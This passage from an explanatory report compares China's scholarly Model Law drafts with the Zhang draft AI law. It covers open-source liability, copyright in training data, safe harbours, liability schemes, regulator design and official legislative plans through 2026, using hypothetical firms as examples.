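Anbei handles medical scans, so it would also have duties under the Personal Information Protection Law. Dorwart thought companies could meet some of the Model Law's requirements through work they already do. For example, they could add the new information for users to their privacy policies and use one impact assessment for both laws.

Dorwart also expected problems over who is responsible for what. Under the data law, the hospital would probably carry the main responsibility if it decided why and how to process the scans and Anbei acted on its instructions. Under the Model Law, Anbei would have most of the duties because it is the provider. He warned that such differences would raise new questions about how to divide liability in commercial contracts, and that overlapping filings and security assessments would further complicate compliance.

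The penalties overlap too. Article 66 of the data law sets the same fixed limits on fines for companies and individuals as Article 61 of the Model Law, but its revenue-based limit is 5% instead of 4%. China's Administrative Penalty Law forbids authorities from fining a company twice for the same act, though two regulators might still investigate Anbei over the same leaked scans.

### Open source

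Chen mainly criticized version 1.0 for not treating open-source models differently. He argued that some come from researchers who cannot afford continuing compliance work, and that such models spread knowledge and put competitive pressure on dominant companies. The definition of a provider supports his concern because it includes anyone who offers AI to the public, even non-commercially. A doctoral student who released a free model could have to file it, keep logs and audit it every two years.

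The drafters responded in version 2.0 with a liability exemption, which is Article 83 in version 3.0. It has two levels:

- Someone who supplies certain code modules needed for AI development, free and as open source, would have no legal liability if they clearly disclosed what the modules do and what risks they carry.
- Someone who supplies AI free and as open source could have their liability reduced or waived if they showed that they had a compliance system meeting national standards and had taken suitable safety measures.

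The first level would help the student who shares a piece of code. The second would do less for Chen's researchers, because they cannot afford a compliance system that meets national standards. Large companies could manage it more easily, and some already release open models for commercial reasons. Kazeeva also points out that the drafters do not define "certain code modules" or explain how much liability would be reduced. If Songyuan released its model free and qualified for a full waiver, an injured patient might be able to claim only against Anbei.

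Other provisions offer money and advice. Article 25 of version 3.0 encourages public bodies and state-owned enterprises to buy open-source products that meet national standards. Article 26 provides for tax relief, such as letting companies deduct more than they spent on open-source research. Under Article 68, the regulator would write compliance guidelines specifically for open-source developers, which could be the most useful measure for a small team.

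Version 3.0 also defines open-source AI, and Kazeeva believes it would be the first law to do so. Under Article 90, the developer must release the system under an open-source licence and make core elements accessible, such as the model's weights, the numbers it learns in training. Depending on the technology, the developer must also provide suitable information about the training data, the parameters or safety. Kazeeva defends this flexible wording because the definition is tied to practical aims, such as letting people modify a model and run it on their own machines. However, a company might publish its weights, reveal almost nothing about its data and still claim the benefits of openness.

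### Training data and copyright

Version 1.0 has little on intellectual property beyond general duties to respect it and a promise to explore rules suited to AI. Under Article 21 of version 3.0, the developer of an open-source foundation model could train the model on copyrighted works without permission or payment, as long as the developer had obtained the works legally and the copyright holder had not expressly refused. The article encourages developers to pay reasonable compensation. Kazeeva thinks this wording leaves open whether payment is compulsory, but it is probably voluntary, since the same article allows use without payment.

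A novelist who objected would therefore have to explicitly refuse, but Article 21 does not explain how to do so or what happens to models already trained on the book. Closed models get no such permission, so companies have a strong incentive to open their models, at authors' expense.

Courts outside China have not settled on one approach. Kazeeva cites a US ruling that training on legally acquired books was fair use, and a Munich ruling that OpenAI infringed copyright in song lyrics ChatGPT had memorised. Article 21 would give Chinese open-source developers more certainty than either ruling gives developers in those countries.

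### Version 3.0's safe harbour and support for small firms

The safe harbour in version 3.0 concerns the liability of generative AI services for infringement, according to MLex's *China's AI law academic proposal highlights fair-use, safe harbor rules* (2025). Chinese law already has a similar rule for online platforms. They are generally not liable for a user's infringing upload if they did not know about it and remove it promptly after a complaint. Generative AI is a harder case because the service produces the content itself, and removing one infringing picture does not stop the model from producing another.

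Zhou and colleagues justify the safe harbour as a balance between innovation and accountability, especially when the cause of the harm is uncertain or many parties contributed to it. For example, when an image generator produces an infringing picture, the user's instructions, the model and the training data may all have played a part. The protection would be easier to defend if a provider had to take reasonable steps to prevent repeated infringement before relying on it.

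Small companies would get tax incentives, support for open source and a system of third-party evaluation. Such evaluation could matter to a company like Anbei, which might lack the staff to test a model as thoroughly as its developer can. Version 1.0 makes few allowances for size, so a company with ten employees would have to carry out the same audit every two years as a technology giant.

The drafters also added protection for whistleblowers in version 3.0. Article 31 of version 1.0 allowed anyone to report unlawful work on negative-list AI and required the regulator to look into it, but did not protect employees from dismissal or other retaliation. Songyuan's engineers would need that protection most when the company assessed its own model under Article 34, because they might be the only people outside management who knew that Songyuan had blamed Anbei for Songyuan's own defect.

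## Why does Zhou want one comprehensive AI law, and who disagrees?

Zhou Hui argues that China's present AI rules rank too low in the legal hierarchy and that China needs one clearly responsible regulator. He made this case in May 2024 in his signed contribution to the Beihang University roundtable, shortly after version 2.0 of the model law appeared. His critics mostly agree that AI needs regulation, but they disagree with him about whether China should write one law now or continue with narrower rules, and about how strict a single law should be.

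### Zhou's case for a single law

Zhou argues that because the existing ministry rules and local laws on AI rank low in the legal hierarchy, they can cover only some subjects and use only some regulatory tools. He concludes that a national law should set the legal boundaries for researching, supplying and using AI, with special rules for high-risk AI and foundation models.

Chinese law does impose the limits he describes. Under the Administrative Licensing Law, a ministry cannot create a new permit through its own rules, and the Administrative Penalty Law lets it set only limited fines. The Model Law's permits and its fines of up to 50 million yuan would therefore both need a legal basis above ministry rules.

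His argument for a central regulator begins with the "nine dragons" problem of overlapping agencies. He concludes that the law should avoid this problem by naming one responsible authority and listing its duties. Cheng Ying, an engineer at a state research institute who helped write the rival Zhang draft, partly supported the premise in the same roundtable. Cheng said companies had complained of overlap between assessments of large models and ethics reviews. But Cheng wanted the law to leave room for later institutional reform, a much more modest step than creating a new National AI Office.

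Zhou also argues that companies need predictable rules. AI changes quickly, so vague risk grades would make it hard for companies to plan and would raise their compliance costs. He therefore prefers a negative list with a clear boundary. In the scheme he described alongside version 2.0, activities on the list would need a permit. Providers outside it would have to file only if they had more than a certain number of users, and pure researchers outside it would not have to file. The user threshold is an improvement on version 1.0, which has none, though companies would still have to wait for the list.

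### Development, security and generative AI

Zhou thinks development and security support each other, so one law should provide for both. He wants the law to remove obstacles to innovation, tolerate some mistakes, and control risks. He also suggests special AI zones, where cities would have more freedom to govern AI within the national legal system.

His work on computing power shows why he wants to combine the two aims. In *中国人工智能算力产业发展的规制困境及其解决路径* (2025), Zhou and Yan Wenguang describe computing power as both a basic input for AI and an important tool for regulating it. They draw a different legal conclusion from each feature of the industry:

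- It needs a lot of money and energy, so the state should offer incentives.
- Its hardware and software supply chains are fragile, so it needs security rules.
- High investment costs can keep out competitors, so it needs antitrust rules.
- Its equipment has to work together, so China needs to coordinate standards with other countries.

These measures can conflict. A subsidy for data centres, for example, might strengthen the few companies that can already afford to build them. That is a decent reason to plan promotion and control together, though lawmakers could also do this by coordinating separate laws.

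Zhou argues that generative AI developers need data, so the law should make special arrangements for copyrighted works and personal information used in training. He proposes both fair use, which requires neither permission nor payment, and statutory licences, which normally require payment but not permission. He would also reduce or waive some duties concerning personal information during the development of foundation models. He wants rules on legal protection and infringement for the content these models produce.

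This may be his best argument for legislation, because ministry rules cannot override the Copyright Law or the Personal Information Protection Law. But the legislature could amend those laws without passing a general AI law. Courts are also settling some questions under existing law. According to Legal 500's *Topics and Regulatory Trends in China’s AI Governance*, the Beijing Internet Court recognised copyright in an AI-generated image where the user had exercised enough creative control, while courts in Suzhou and Shanghai refused it where the human contribution was too small.

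### How Zhou would keep the law up to date

A comprehensive law could soon become outdated, so where lawmakers cannot yet settle a question, Zhou would have them state a principle and add the details later. He developed the idea in *人工智能综合性立法及其实现* ("Comprehensive AI Legislation and How to Achieve It"), a 2025 article in the journal 法学研究. Wang Yi, an editor at the CASS Institute of Law, cites the article in *可信任导向下人工智能立法的目的重构与规范展开* (2026) for a model that combines general provisions, detailed rules and regular updates.

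Wang Yi also draws on Zhou's article for a scheme that divides an AI system's life into seven stages: design, development, training, deployment, operation, iteration and retirement. During design and development, a company would be liable unless it proved it was not at fault. Training and deployment would combine strict and fault-based liability. Once the system was operating in public, strict liability would be the main rule, so a company running a public chatbot could be liable for harm even if it had taken reasonable care.

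The scheme would be much stricter for such a company than version 1.0's reversed burden of proof. Courts would also have to decide which stage caused the harm, which could be difficult when a company keeps retraining a model already in use.

### The Zhang draft: one law, but a lighter one

Zhang Linghan, a professor at China University of Political Science and Law, also wants a single AI law. In *中国需要一部怎样的《人工智能法》?* ("What Kind of AI Law Does China Need?", 2024), Zhang argues that because AI's future is uncertain, China should adopt a law of general principles that aims to promote development, and complete the system gradually. In the roundtable, Zhang described China as a leading country that is still catching up, and concluded that the law should reduce companies' duties and leave some room for error.

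Zhang and six co-authors had published their own bill, *Artificial Intelligence Law of the People's Republic of China* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2024), in March 2024. It lists technological innovation first among the law's aims, followed by the healthy development of the industry, with security and individual rights later in the same article. Version 1.0 of the Model Law also promotes innovation, so the two proposals differ more in their rules than in their stated aims.

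| | Model Law | Zhang draft |
|---|---|---|
| What triggers strict supervision | Being on the negative list, which requires a permit (version 1.0) | Being "critical AI", which requires registration and extra safety measures |
| Regulator | A new National AI Office (version 1.0) | Existing government departments, with a coordination mechanism |
| Copyrighted training data | Free use for open-source foundation models unless the owner refuses (version 3.0) | Free use for any developer, subject to limits on purpose and harm |
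| Who must prove or disprove fault | The company must disprove it, for all AI (version 1.0) | The provider must disprove it, but only for critical AI |
| Free and open-source AI | Covered, with conditional relief from liability (version 3.0) | Outside the law |
| Maximum company fine | 50 million yuan or 4% of annual revenue (version 1.0) | 50 million yuan or 5% of annual revenue |

Article 50 of the Zhang draft defines critical AI as including AI used in critical information infrastructure, AI with a major effect on a person's life, freedom or dignity, and foundation models above a certain level of computing power, parameters and use. Other laws and regulations could add more types.

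Linhe, the imaginary maker of power-grid software, would almost certainly fall into the infrastructure category. It could build the software without the prior permit that version 1.0 might require. Once the authorities notified Linhe that it was a provider of critical AI, it would have seven working days to register. It would also need a safety management team, an emergency plan and a risk assessment at least once a year. Article 49 leaves permit requirements in other laws in place, so Linhe might still need permission under energy law.

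The named categories make it easier for companies to tell which rules apply to them than version 1.0's unwritten list did, although the thresholds for foundation models are still missing. Article 61's test of harm is also better than version 1.0's because it clearly covers harm from an AI system's own errors.

The Zhang draft's approach to supervision does much less to solve the problem that worries Zhou Hui. Articles 58 to 60 would leave each department to write and enforce AI rules in its own field, with a national mechanism to coordinate the departments. China would not need to create a new agency, but Linhe could still face several regulators with overlapping demands.

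### Copyright, liability and open source in the two drafts

Article 24 of the Zhang draft would let a developer train a model on copyrighted data without permission or payment if the use differed from the data's original purpose or function, did not interfere with the data's normal use, and did not unreasonably harm the owner. A novelist could not refuse this use, as version 3.0 of the Model Law would allow, but could argue that a model producing similar novels caused unreasonable harm. The developer would have to credit its data sources conspicuously, though it is unclear how it could do this for a model trained on millions of works.

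The Zhang draft sets a lighter liability rule for ordinary AI. That rule would make little difference to a patient harmed by the scan-reading service in the earlier example, because medical software that can miss a tumour would probably count as critical AI.

Article 90 would generally make companies that build on a foundation model responsible for unlawful uses. The model's provider would share liability if it knew, or should have known, about them and failed to act, but this rule would not apply to open-source models. Cheng argued in the roundtable that service providers often have little control over the technology, so holding them solely liable would discourage innovation. Article 90 only partly addresses this concern, because a service provider may still be unable to correct the underlying model.

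The Zhang draft is stricter than Version 1.0 in some respects. Its revenue-based fine is higher. Article 35 would let anyone whose rights AI significantly affects ask for an explanation, reject a fully automated decision and have it made again with human involvement, while Version 1.0 gives only users a right to an explanation. Article 77 would require developers of general-purpose AI to use techniques such as value alignment, which means training a system to act in line with human values. They would also have to assess the AI's safety regularly and report the results.

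Article 95 undermines some of these protections by excluding all free and open-source AI. A company could spend heavily on a powerful model, release it free as open source and avoid the duties that Article 50 would otherwise trigger. The draft also does not define open source. Version 3.0's conditional relief addresses the risks of the largest models better.

Wang and colleagues contrast the Model Law's centralised, precautionary approach with the Zhang draft's flexible, pro-innovation one. They are drafters of version 3.0 of the Model Law, so they are comparing their own project with a rival. The permit rules fit this contrast well, but the Zhang draft's fines and rights for affected people fit it less well. The Model Law has also moved closer to the Zhang draft on open source and innovation since version 1.0.

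### The case for sector rules first

Zhi Zhenfeng, a researcher at the same CASS institute as Zhou, would postpone a unified law. In a July 2026 interview with Legal Daily, Zhi argued that AI's uses differ so much between industries that rules for each field can be more precise, and that a comprehensive law might contain little more than vague principles. Lawmakers could meanwhile learn what works from court cases, local laws and experiments.

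China Daily's *AI governance calls for effective legislation* (2026) merges Zhi's answers with those of Dai Xin of Peking University, so English readers may not realize whose argument this is. In the Chinese interview, Dai placed more emphasis on a high-level framework that would identify the values at stake and establish who decides what.

Zhi said lawmakers would need to understand how AI develops, how industries use it, and how existing rules and supervision work in practice before they could write a unified law. These conditions are sensible, but Zhi gave no test for when lawmakers know enough. Because AI keeps changing, the conditions could justify waiting almost indefinitely.

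Zhi also wants to raise the rules on algorithm filing, transparency and safety assessment to a higher legal level when the time is right, and so accepts much of Zhou Hui's argument about legal rank. They still disagree about whether higher-level rules should form a single law, and whether experiments should come before that law or take place under it, as in Zhou's special zones.

Other scholars have their own reasons for caution:

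- The CASS scholar Zhou Hanhua, in *论我国人工智能立法的定位* (2024), argues that China has partly treated AI as a matter of controlling online content, which does not suit a new productive technology. He would revise different branches of law in small, quick steps, because a single rigid law could do lasting damage.
- Mei Xiaying of the University of International Business and Economics, in *人工智能立法的基本问题* (2025), argues that a unified law for a new technology needs a new and systematic basis. Lawmakers have not yet completed that change in thinking, so the time is not fully ripe.
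- Xu Wei and Zhang Limei (2024), in *人工智能立法*, point out that the EU needed a common law partly to stop its member states from making conflicting rules. China does not have this problem. They still favour a general law, but with separate rules for particular uses.

Wang Yi criticizes Zhou Hui's 2025 article as an example of theories that try to balance several values, arguing that dividing weight between efficiency, safety and innovation cannot work when technology changes so quickly. Wang Yi would instead make public trust the purpose of a dedicated AI law. The two disagree more about the law's foundations than about whether to have one. Even under a law based on trust, a regulator would still have to decide whether the safety gained from a permit was worth the delay.

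Even some of Zhou's co-drafters favour a gradual route. Wang and colleagues recommend starting with guidance from courts and agencies, local experiments and small laws for urgent problems while China develops a comprehensive law. Their position is quite close to Zhi's, which suggests that scholars can work on the Model Law without believing that the legislature should pass it soon.

### What the state has done since 2023

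The State Council listed a draft AI law in its 2023 and 2024 plans. According to Wang and colleagues, the science ministry confirmed in August 2024 that the draft was on the council's agenda. The legislature was more cautious. Its five-year plan of September 2023 did not mention an AI law, as Xu and Zhang note, and its 2024 plan referred more loosely to projects on the "healthy development" of AI.

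*China's legislature weighs AI regulation, cites need for research, gradual approach* (MLex, 2025) reports that Zhou Guangquan, a vice-chair of the legislature's Constitution and Law Committee, told a Beijing forum in spring 2025 that a comprehensive law was not urgent. He was also reluctant to draw on the risk-based approach of the EU's AI Act. This was discouraging for both groups of scholars, whose drafts regulate riskier AI more strictly, but the legislature could still reject the EU's categories and write its own.

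Legal 500 reports that AI legislation nevertheless appeared in the legislature's 2025 plan. That year's amendment to the Cybersecurity Law added an article on AI that requires the state to support innovation while strengthening ethics, risk prevention and safety supervision. This slightly weakens Zhou Hui's complaint about legal rank, but the article sets no detailed duties for companies.

Regulators also continued to introduce narrower rules: labels for AI-generated content in September 2025, a national system of AI ethics review in March 2026 and rules for AI companions in July 2026. Several agencies still share supervision, led by the Cyberspace Administration. So far, practice has been closer to Zhi's sector-first approach and the Zhang draft's shared supervision than to the Model Law.

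The plans published on 11 May 2026 partly supported both sides. The State Council promised to speed up "comprehensive legislation" on the healthy development of AI, as quoted by Legal Daily. It also promised laws on shared needs such as data, computing power and algorithms, and on important uses of AI. The legislature's Standing Committee asked the responsible bodies to step up research and drafting, but it set no date for a review, which it would schedule only as circumstances allowed.

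The State Council's phrase 综合性立法 ("comprehensive legislation") also appears in the title of Zhou Hui's 2025 article. That is weak evidence of influence, because other scholars had used the phrase too. In 2024, for example, Xu and Zhang used it to describe a proposal by the scholar Shen Weixing. Legal 500 presents the Model Law and the Zhang draft as indications of academic thinking and does not credit either with shaping an official text. It adds that the authorities had not published an official draft.

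At the end of July 2026, the National Development and Reform Commission, China's main economic planning agency, pledged to advance AI legislation, according to MLex's *China targets AI infrastructure bottlenecks, pushes AI law under new 5-year plan* (2026). That autumn, Yang Xiangbin, who heads the Justice Ministry's bureau for public legal services, also urged China to move ahead with AI-related legislation at a conference that Beijing News reported on 2 November in *司法部杨向斌：数字时代下应推进人工智能相关立法* (2026).
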